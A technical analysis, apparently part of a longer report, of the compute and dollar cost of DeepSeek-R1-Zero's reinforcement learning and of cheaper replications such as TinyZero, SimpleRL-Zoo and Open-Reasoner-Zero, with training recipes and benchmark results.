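One likely reason is that each chip had few answers to work on. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, only 16 per chip. V3 also divides most of its weights into 256 blocks per layer, called experts, and sends each token to 8 of them. DeepSeek says that it spread the experts over several servers but doesn't say how many. If each copy of the model was spread over 32 chips, it would decode 512 answers at once, and an average expert would process 16 tokens per pass, far fewer than the roughly 295 needed to keep an H800's arithmetic units busy. Tokens must also travel over the H800's slower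 links to reach experts on other chips.

Long answers are the other likely reason. The run had 650 rounds of generation, so a round and its 16 updates took about 18 minutes on average. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second per user. At that speed, an answer takes 11 minutes to reach the first length limit and 22 minutes to reach the second. If every round contained one answer that reached the limit, generation would have taken at least 143 of the 198 hours, however many chips DeepSeek had used.

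To reduce the waiting, DeepSeek sped up the longest answers with a part of V3 that predicts tokens in advance. The full model checks these predictions in a single pass, so an answer can grow by more than one token per pass. DeepSeek also kept extra copies of the busiest experts and ran the answer checkers during generation, because the checks took a long time. When a phase ended, the system moved that phase's models out of GPU memory to make room for the next. The 143 hours may therefore be too high, but even half that would be a large part of the run.

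### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest omission is the cost of training the base model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for turning it into a chatbot. That is 2,788,000 GPU-hours in total, or $5.576 million at the same $2 price. R1-Zero started from the model as it stood before the last of these stages, which had taken 2,783,000 GPU-hours to train. Reinforcement learning added 3.6% to that. Adding the whole R1 project brings the total to 2.93 million GPU-hours and about $5.9 million.

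V3 took little compute to train for its size. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3 took, to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text.

A university group can download V3-Base for free, so the 101,000 GPU-hours are the more relevant figure for a replication. Memory is also an obstacle. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, and a server with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model doesn't fit on one such server for generation. Training needs several times more memory. These limits are much less severe for smaller models.

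DeepSeek also mentions work that it did not price:

- **Pilot experiments.** DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, and the results persuaded it to go on to the full-size model. It gives no GPU-hours for this stage.
- **Other runs and failed attempts.** DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero recipe to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared GRPO with PPO and fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's data. The supplement to the *Nature* paper also has a section on unsuccessful attempts. None of these has a line in the cost table.
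- **Reward models.** For the last part of R1's training, DeepSeek trained two networks to score helpfulness and safety, on 66,000 and 106,000 examples. The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1. The table has no separate entry for them, although the 41,000 GPU-hours may include them.
- **Staff and data.** Human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style and checked the versions that a language model then produced from their examples. Engineers built test cases for more than 7,600 programming problems.

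There may also have been an earlier reasoning model. The V3 report, which came out a month before R1, describes improving V3's chatbot version with answers from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", so DeepSeek must have had a working model of this kind by December 2024. The table already covers that model if it was a checkpoint from the same run, but not if it came from an earlier run.

The fine-tuning itself takes too little compute to matter much. The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens. At V3's pretraining rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, two or three passes through this set would take around 2,000 GPU-hours.

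### The estimate before DeepSeek published its figures

For most of 2025, readers had to estimate R1-Zero's cost from its training settings, and the first version of the paper gave few of them. Shortly after the release, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning had taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. It took the number of steps and the average answer length from DeepSeek's graphs. It based the number of answers per step on DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. It also assumed that reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as V3's pretraining had.

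| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average answer (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 (assumed) |
| Total text (tokens) | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| H800-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The dollar estimate was five times too high, which is not bad given how little DeepSeek had disclosed. The FLOP estimate was nearly 50 times too high, but the dollar error was smaller because the estimate also assumed that the chips ran about ten times more efficiently than they did. Epoch AI calculated that pretraining had used 23% of the chips' peak speed, based on their 8-bit rating. On the same scale, R1-Zero's training used about 2.3%.

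Epoch AI had noted that reinforcement learning would cost as much as pretraining only if it used the chips about five times less efficiently, at around 5% of peak, and judged efficiency that low unrealistic. DeepSeek's numbers imply an efficiency in that range or below it, even after counting attention and the reference copy. Reinforcement learning still cost far less than pretraining because it involved so little text.

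Epoch AI's compute estimate may be too high because of how it interpreted batch size. Epoch AI took DeepSeek's earlier batch size of 1,024 as the number of questions and multiplied it by 64 answers per question. But the batch size of 512 in *DeepSeek-R1* counts answers. If the earlier batch size did too, multiplying by 64 was unnecessary. Removing that factor lowers the estimate to just under 10²² FLOP, close to the figure from DeepSeek's settings.

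An estimate based on the correct FLOP count and the efficiency of pretraining would have been about 7,700 GPU-hours, or $15,000, which is one-thirteenth of the actual cost. A group that budgets for reinforcement learning this way, using the efficiency it knows from pretraining or fine-tuning, could also underestimate the cost.

### The dispute over the headline figure

People doubted DeepSeek's account of its resources before the $294,000 figure appeared. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported his remarks and several experts' view that DeepSeek's claims were misleading or untrue. Wang gave no evidence in the remarks Fortune quotes. Even if he was right, DeepSeek could have used only some of those chips for any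 one run.

Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the cost of training V3. The model's size and training data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, and the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported are more than enough for that. They imply that the GPUs ran at only 23% of their peak speed, so the reported cost was surprisingly high.

The same test can check whether DeepSeek understated the GPU-hours for R1-Zero. The reported 101,000 GPU-hours is many times what the run's arithmetic would need at ordinary efficiency, so it is hard to argue that the figure is too small for the run it describes. Outsiders have no way to check how many other runs DeepSeek made first.

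The September figure revived the argument. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for US rivals, and predicted that the paper would reignite debate. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* opened the same way. Readers of such reports could easily conclude that training a model like R1 from scratch costs $294,000.

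DeepSeek's table gives $294,000 as the cost of three stages of work on top of an existing model, V3, not as the full cost of building R1. The V3 report states that its own figure of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* included the roughly $6 million for the base model in the same paragraph as the $294,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure leaves out the base model, but it put outside estimates for V3 at tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

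Estimates far above $294,000 probably count different expenses. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek had paid for hardware. That money bought chips for all of the company's work over several years, including its public service. The $294,000 is what it would cost to rent 512 of those chips for about 12 days. Some coverage compared a US company's total spending with DeepSeek's rental figure, which makes the cost gap between the companies look much larger than it is.

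According to press reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI thought that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, part of R1's ability would have come from compute that OpenAI paid for. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's pretraining data, which came from the web, contained many answers that those models had written. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs. He thought that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them, because other laboratories had achieved strong results when they tried to replicate it.

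## TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zoo: training small models on a few GPUs

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, two university groups reported training much smaller models with the same general method. One group, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model to solve a number puzzle using two GPUs. The other, led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), used school and competition math problems and had trained ten base models by March. Both groups published their code.

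### TinyZero and the Countdown puzzle

The Berkeley project applied zero RL to two arithmetic tasks, multiplication and a puzzle from the television game show Countdown. In the puzzle, the model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using every number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 4, 7, 12 and 30 and the target is 46, one solution is 7 × 4 + 30 − 12. The sum 30 + 12 + 4 also equals 46, but it isn't valid because it leaves out the 7.

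Solving a Countdown puzzle usually means trying several combinations, checking each total and starting again when one fails. A model that learns to do this in writing will solve more puzzles, so Countdown is a convenient test of whether reinforcement learning can produce searching and self-checking. The reward is also easy to compute. A program gives the full reward if the equation uses the right numbers and equals the target. Any correct equation counts, so the training set needs no reference solutions.

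*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, learned to search and to verify its own work in this way. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, did not learn to reason. Models of up to 1.5 billion parameters fit on a single GPU, according to the instructions for training them, but those instructions don't include how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned. The effect therefore appears somewhere between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, at least for this puzzle and this family of models.

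The 3-billion-parameter model needs two GPUs, probably because of memory. The settings in the instructions include a critic, so the script uses PPO and trains two networks, the policy and the critic. A common training setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. At 3 billion parameters each, the two networks would need 96 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte card holds. At 1.5 billion, they would need 48 gigabytes, which leaves room for the KV cache.

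### The $30 claim

Pan and colleagues advertise that anyone can see the effect for less than $30. Their instructions give the number of GPUs but not the chip type or running time, so the GPU-hours are uncertain. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) prices an H100-hour at $2.49 in its comparison of training costs. At that price, $30 pays for 12 GPU-hours, or two H100s for six hours. Cheaper cards would allow a longer run for the same money.

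The $30 covers one run with settings that already work. It leaves out whatever the group spent on earlier attempts.

Some press coverage made a much larger claim. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated the R1 model, and mentioned DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for building its model. But the article also quoted Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the project, as writing that the group had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game".

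The Berkeley group reproduced a training effect on a narrow task, not DeepSeek's model. A 3-billion-parameter model that learns to search for sums does not gain R1's ability in programming, science or competition mathematics. The comparison with $6 million is also misleading, because nearly all of that money went into training V3, and the group skipped the equivalent step by downloading a base model.

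### One recipe for ten base models

The HKUST group began with a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it with PPO on 8,000 competition problems, and wrote in a blog post, *7B Model and 8K Examples*, that they had done much of the work before R1 came out. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% (from 5 to 10 of the 30 problems), and its average over five tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems instead lowered the average to 26.5%.

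Because a specialized Qwen model might be an unusually good starting point, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) applied one recipe to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Six are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the other four are from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The recipe uses GRPO and has the following settings:

- **Rollouts.** Each iteration draws 1,024 questions and samples 8 answers to each, or 8,192 rollouts. An answer can be up to 8,192 tokens long.
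- **Reward.** A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. There is no reward for format.
- **Problems.** The group made three sets of about 8,000 problems each from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, whose difficulty levels run from 1 to 5. The easy set combines GSM8K with level 1 of MATH. The medium set covers levels 1 to 4 and the hard set levels 3 to 5.
- **Prompt.** Weaker models see a short prompt that asks only for step-by-step reasoning. Stronger ones also have to put the final answer in a box, a standard way of marking it in mathematical typesetting. In early tests, the longer prompt often led weak models to write nonsense.

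A run of 100 iterations generates 819,200 rollouts, about 15% of the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training. It draws 102,400 questions from a set of 8,000, so each question is used about 13 times, while R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times. The trainer splits each iteration into batches of 256. If 256 is the number of questions per batch, a run makes about 400 weight updates, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

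SimpleRL-Zoo also changes GRPO to give every token in a group of answers the same weight, as ByteDance did. The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer before combining the answers. Each token of a long wrong answer is therefore penalized less than each token of a short wrong one, which can favour long wrong answers.

### Test results

All ten models improved. The averages in the table cover six mathematics tests, and the AIME columns give the mean score over 32 attempts at the 2024 problems. All figures are percentages.

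| Base model | Training set | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | hard | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | hard | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |
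| Mistral-v0.1-7B | easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |

Weak and strong models differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. GSM8K accounts for 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's total gain, with its score rising from 39.7% to 79.2%, and for 68% of Mistral-v0.1-7B's. Both models trained on the easy set, which contains GSM8K's training problems, and both could still solve almost no AIME problems. Mistral-Small-24B and the larger Qwen models also improved on tests much harder than their training data.

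The smallest Qwen model, which failed to learn reasoning on Countdown, gained almost 9 points on average in SimpleRL-Zoo. Most of the gain came from easier tests such as MATH, where its score rose from 15.8% to 34.4%. Solving more ordinary problems may require less capability than learning to search through combinations, so failure on one task does not show that a model is too small for zero RL.

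SimpleRL-Zoo reached 27.2% on the AIME with Qwen-2.5-32B, well below the 47% that DeepSeek and the 50% that ByteDance reported with the same base model. SimpleRL-Zoo used easier problems, shorter answers and fewer updates, and its experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

Training on mathematics also raised scores in other subjects. Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to medicine. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Zeng and colleagues interpret such results as strong generalization, but the 8,000 mathematics problems used in training contain almost no law or medicine. The model must have already known most of the answers and learned to work towards one and state it clearly. Some of the gain in mathematics could also come from making better use of what the base model already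 knew.

Akgül and colleagues tested five of the released models again and mostly found smaller gains.

| Base model | Average in *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Average in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 18.2 → 28.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 35.1 → 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 22.9 → 46.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 35.3 → 40.9 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 5.6 → 5.5 |

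Differences in prompts may explain some of the gap. The HKUST group trained and tested its larger Qwen models with Qwen's chat format, while Akgül and colleagues used a plain text prompt. Prompts can't explain the Mistral result, because the two used for that model are nearly identical. Something else in the testing must have made a large difference, perhaps the way the program finds the final answer in the text. Akgül and colleagues were also promoting their own cheaper training method, which looks better when the reinforcement-learning scores are low. The retest supports the claim that training helped the Qwen models but makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

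### GPU-hours and cost

According to the project's code repository, *simpleRL reason* (2025), the group trained its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on 16 H100s for about 15 hours, or roughly 100 iterations, and its 32-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s for a day and a half. Training the smallest Qwen model requires at least one A100 or H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model size | GPUs | Hours | H100-hours | Cost at $2.49 per hour |
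|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 14 billion | 16 H100 | 15 | 240 | $598 |
| 32 billion | 64 H100 | 36 | 2,304 | $5,737 |

The cost table in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* lists $600 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $5,737 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which agrees with this calculation. The agreement confirms only the multiplication, because Akgül and colleagues took the running times from the HKUST group. They estimate $200, or about 80 H100-hours, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by scaling down the 7-billion-parameter run.

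The 15 hours must be approximate for at least some of the models. A 14-billion-parameter model needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as a 7-billion-parameter one, and its weights take twice as long to read from memory. The two are unlikely to take the same time to train unless the larger one generated much shorter answers.

A university group with one server of eight H100s could repeat the 7-billion-parameter run in about 30 hours if the speed per GPU stayed the same. A single H100 would need ten days even if training fitted into its memory, which it doesn't in the usual setup. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 112 gigabytes before it generates anything.

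The limit on answer length keeps the run short. An H100 takes about 4 milliseconds to read the model's 14 gigabytes of weights, which it does once per token, so an answer that reaches 8,192 tokens takes about 35 seconds when generated alone. An iteration lasts about nine minutes on average, so waiting for one long answer delays the update far less than in R1-Zero's training, where one answer at the limit used later in training could take over 20 minutes.

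The run still used only a small share of the GPUs' capacity. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the 0.8 million rollouts would contain about 0.8 billion tokens, and generating and training on them would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 6% of what the GPUs could have performed in 240 hours at their rated speed. This is somewhat higher than the 3.5% estimated for R1-Zero, but both estimates depend in the same way on the assumed answer length.

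GPU time can grow faster than model size. The 7-billion-parameter run used about 1 GPU-second per rollout. If the 32-billion-parameter run also lasted 100 iterations, it used about 10 GPU-seconds per rollout, for a model less than five times as large. Its training command splits each copy of the model across eight GPUs during generation, compared with two for the smaller model, so the GPUs have to exchange more data. Its answers may also have been longer.

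These figures cover one successful run per model, but comparing training choices took many more. For Mistral-Small-24B alone, Zeng and colleagues tried at least three other group sizes and eight starting points with different amounts of earlier fine-tuning. A lab can skip these extra runs if it only copies the final recipe, but it needs them to find out why the recipe works.

### Penalties for the wrong format

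DeepSeek's recipe includes a format reward, which SimpleRL-Zoo leaves out. Zeng and colleagues tested a strict version that gave −1 to any answer without a boxed result. Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote much longer answers without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but its accuracy fell later in the run and its answers became much shorter.

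Such a penalty can reinforce wrong reasoning over correct reasoning because of formatting. For example, a group of eight answers might contain one that is correct and boxed (reward 1), two that are correct but unboxed (−1), three that are wrong but boxed (0), and two that are wrong and unboxed (−1). The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.70. The advantage formula therefore gives each correct unboxed answer −0.90, which makes its reasoning less likely after the update, and each wrong boxed answer +0.54, which makes its reasoning more likely.

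If the reward depended only on correctness, all three correct answers would get the same positive advantage. The recipe still needs some formatting so that the program can find the final answer in the text.

This explanation fits Llama well but Qwen-2.5-7B less well, because Qwen rarely incurred the penalty at first and got worse only later. A format reward also does not always fail. DeepSeek used one successfully, though its base model, V3-Base, is far stronger and DeepSeek's rule may have been milder.

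### Problems that match the model's ability

SimpleRL-Zoo compared all three problem sets on two models, with opposite results. Mistral-v0.1-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and on the hard set its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one, where its answers became shorter.

Much of this is explained by groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct, which give no learning signal. Before training, Mistral-v0.1-7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K problems and 4.2% of MATH problems. If every question in a benchmark had the same chance of success, 15% of its groups of eight would be all wrong on GSM8K and 71% on MATH. The share would be higher still on the hard set, which leaves out the easiest MATH problems. Qwen-2.5-7B started at 88.2% on GSM8K and 64.6% on MATH, so 37% of its groups would be all correct on GSM8K but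 only 3% on MATH. Real questions differ in difficulty, which raises all these shares.

A lack of signal can explain why Mistral stopped learning but not why its answers kept growing. Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in the long answers.

A team with a small budget can estimate this risk before training. Sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred problems takes a small fraction of the compute for one training iteration, and it shows roughly how many problems would get both correct and incorrect answers. The best set of problems will still change as the model improves, and SimpleRL-Zoo used a fixed set for each run.

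### Larger groups and more random sampling

The group size also affected accuracy and training stability. On Mistral-Small-24B, Zeng and colleagues found that average accuracy after 100 iterations was about 6 points higher with 32 answers per question than with 8. With 1 or 4, training became unstable, and answers quickly grew longer without a matching gain in accuracy.

Part of the benefit probably comes from hard questions. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, going from 8 answers to 32 cuts the chance that all of them are wrong from 66% to 19%, and a group of all wrong answers provides no training signal. More answers also make the mean and standard deviation in the advantage formula more reliable. With only one answer, there is nothing to compare it with and the formula would always give an advantage of 0, so the software has to treat that case separately.

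The comparison fixed the number of iterations, so larger groups used more computation. With 1,024 questions per iteration, groups of 32 answers produce about 3.3 million rollouts in 100 iterations, four times as many as groups of 8. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether researchers with a fixed budget should sample more answers per question or train for more iterations. Using 256 questions with 32 answers each would take the same amount of computation per iteration as the standard setting, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* does not report that test.

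Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, adds no rollouts. Qwen-2.5-0.5B generally did better when trained at temperatures of 1.0 or 1.2 than at 0.6 or 0.8. Models trained at high temperatures also needed a high temperature during testing, because they often repeated themselves when they always chose the most likely token.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

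In the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments, supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved Mistral-Small-24B's initial performance but left it worse after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning first was the usual order before R1, and it can teach weak base models to follow instructions, which they often ignore.

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions for either 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, both versions started with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off at lower accuracy, and the version fine-tuned for longer levelled off lowest. Both were also less likely to check their work or list alternative cases.

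The group repeated the experiment with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers. Each fine-tuning step used 512 examples. The table gives the scores of the best model from the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning steps | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
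| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

Just 20 steps, or about 10,000 examples, reduced the final average by 5 points. Nearly all of the loss was on harder problems, such as those from the AMC, a competition that leads up to the AIME, while GSM8K scores hardly changed.

Fine-tuning on short solutions may teach the model to go straight to an answer, leaving less variety in the attempts that reinforcement learning uses. Long solutions seem to have a different effect. In their earlier blog post, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning for the same 8,000 problems before reinforcement learning, and the final average was 50.9%, compared with 48.8% without that step. DeepSeek also fine-tuned on long answers before the reinforcement learning for R1. The Mistral-Small-24B result is therefore evidence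 only against starting with short, conventional answers. It also covers only 100 iterations, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Longer answers and self-checking

When a model's answers get longer during training, researchers often take this as a sign that it has begun to reflect on its work. To test this, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse answers to olympiad problems from different stages of training. They looked for four behaviours: going back after an error, checking intermediate results, breaking a problem into smaller goals and working through all possible cases.

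The models changed in different ways:

- **Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B** often showed these behaviours before training. Their answers got longer, but the behaviours became hardly more common.
- **Mistral-Small-24B** rarely verified its work or went back at first. By the end, about half of its answers did so.
- **Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B** came to verify results and work through cases about three to four times as often as before.
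- **Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B** mainly learned to divide problems into smaller goals, which they did four to five times as often.
- **Mistral-v0.1-7B** wrote longer answers but showed no growth in any of the four.

Average answer length can also rise because more answers hit the length limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of answers that the limit cut off and the average length of the rest. For most models, the limit cut off fewer than 5% of answers. The share was high for Mistral-v0.1-7B, which fits the gibberish it produced. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B can handle only about 4,000 tokens, and changes in its average length came mostly from answers that were cut off. The length of its finished answers stayed about the same.

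Counting words is an unreliable way to detect self-checking. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" remained rare in DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers throughout training, but an analysis using GPT-4o showed a clear rise in verification and other reasoning behaviours. For example, the model would recalculate an intermediate result without saying so. DeepSeek's count of "wait" in R1-Zero's answers may also have missed checks that didn't use the word.

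GPT-4o may also overcount beneficial behaviours, because it was instructed to look actively for them and emphasize them. Since its instructions were the same at every stage of training, the changes over time are more reliable than the absolute shares. The rise for Mistral-Small-24B, from almost none to about half, is also too large to dismiss as overcounting.

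## Open-Reasoner-Zero and other 32-billion-parameter runs

SimpleRL-Zoo's run on Qwen2.5-32B ended at 27.2% on the AIME, about 20 points below DeepSeek's result from the same base model. In March 2025, two Chinese companies, each working with Tsinghua University, reported that they had caught up with DeepSeek. The AI company StepFun developed Open-Reasoner-Zero, and ByteDance did the run described in *DAPO*.

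Both teams compared their results with DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. It was testing whether zero RL on a smaller model could match distillation, which here means fine-tuning the same base model on R1's written answers. The base model scored 47.0% on the AIME after zero RL and 72.6% after distillation. Both replications were therefore trying to match a result from the method that DeepSeek considered weaker at this model size.

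### The Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained four Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used PPO without most of the usual additions. An answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. The prompt told the model where to put its answer, and the base model picked up the format early in training. They also left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so they didn't have to run that model during training. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, such penalties slowed training and lowered the final scores.

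Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set has about 129,000 problems, against 8,000 in SimpleRL-Zoo. They come from public collections, including AIME contests up to 2023, and from programs that generate reasoning puzzles. The set excludes proofs and multiple-choice questions, which the answer checker can't grade reliably, and problems that a language model solved too often or never. In a comparison of data sizes, a model trained only on the 7,500 problems in MATH soon stopped improving.

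Each step draws 128 questions and samples 64 answers to each. The 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,100 steps, enough to cover each question about once. The team then selected roughly 13,000 problems that the model had answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps while lowering the learning rate. Large groups of answers are useful for problems this hard. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, only 4% of groups of 64 contain no correct answer.

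In PPO, the advantage of a token depends on how the critic's predictions of the final reward change afterwards, through a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V(s_t) is the critic's prediction from the text up to token t, and r_t is the reward at that token, which is 0 until the end of the answer. Hu's group set both parameters, γ and λ, to 1. All the intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves

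A_t = R − V(s_t)

where R is the final reward. Suppose a correct answer starts with a prediction of 0.3, which rises to 0.9 once the model has found the key step. The opening tokens get an advantage of +0.7 and the tokens after the key step get +0.1. GRPO would give all of them the same value. (The trainer also rescales advantages across the batch, which this example leaves out.)

A common setting for λ is 0.95, which works badly for long answers. The weight on a change in prediction shrinks by 5% with each additional token, so a change 100 tokens later gets 0.6% of the full weight and one 1,000 tokens later gets almost nothing. The training signal for early tokens then comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions, and the critic's output layer starts from random values. In the group's comparison, λ = 0.95 made learning slower and less stable. Setting γ below 1 discounts later rewards,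 which favours short answers, and answers did become shorter.

The trainer updates the policy once per batch, while it is still the same policy that wrote the answers. The ratio that PPO clips is therefore exactly 1, and clipping has no effect. The critic makes 12 smaller updates on the same answers. Hu's group found that one policy update per batch worked better than several, but every policy update then has to wait for a new round of generation.

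### Scores nearly identical to DeepSeek's

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Difference in questions | 0.3 of 30 | 3 of 500 | 1 of 198 |

MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues describe their results as superior to DeepSeek's on all three tests. They averaged their scores over 16 answers per question, or 480 answers on the AIME. The standard error from random sampling can be as high as 2.3 points on the AIME, twice the difference between the two models' scores, and 0.9 points on GPQA Diamond, also more than the difference. Only the MATH500 difference is larger than the sampling error of the group's own score. DeepSeek's score has sampling error too, and DeepSeek ran its own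 tests, perhaps with other settings, so the two models are best treated as equal.

A retest by Akgül and colleagues gave Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B far lower scores than the original ones, 6.7% on the AIME and 64.6% on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher in the same retest, with 12.1% and 73.2%. A much larger model trained in the same way is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so something probably went wrong in prompting or grading the larger one. The retest used a plain prompt without the reasoning and answer markers used throughout the model's training. The retest is therefore weak evidence against the original scores, but it suggests that the model depends heavily on its prompt.

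### A tenth of the steps but more answers

Open-Reasoner-Zero trained for 1,200 steps, roughly a tenth of DeepSeek's more than 10,000, as Hu's group reports. But each of its steps uses 128 × 64 = 8,192 answers, compared with 512 in the published settings for R1-Zero, so generating the answers and updating the weights each take about 16 times as much arithmetic per step.

| Run | Policy updates | Answers per update | Total answers |
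|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 1,200 | 8,192 | 9.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 10,000 | 512 (assumed) | 5.1 million |
| ByteDance | 5,000 | 512 | 2.6 million, plus discarded answers |

On these figures, Open-Reasoner-Zero used nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek. The figure of 512 answers per update is an assumption carried over from the larger R1-Zero, because DeepSeek describes the settings of its 32-billion-parameter run separately. Open-Reasoner-Zero would have used fewer answers only if DeepSeek's batch had been larger than about 980. If DeepSeek had used 8,192 answers per update, the claim of a tenth would hold for answers too.

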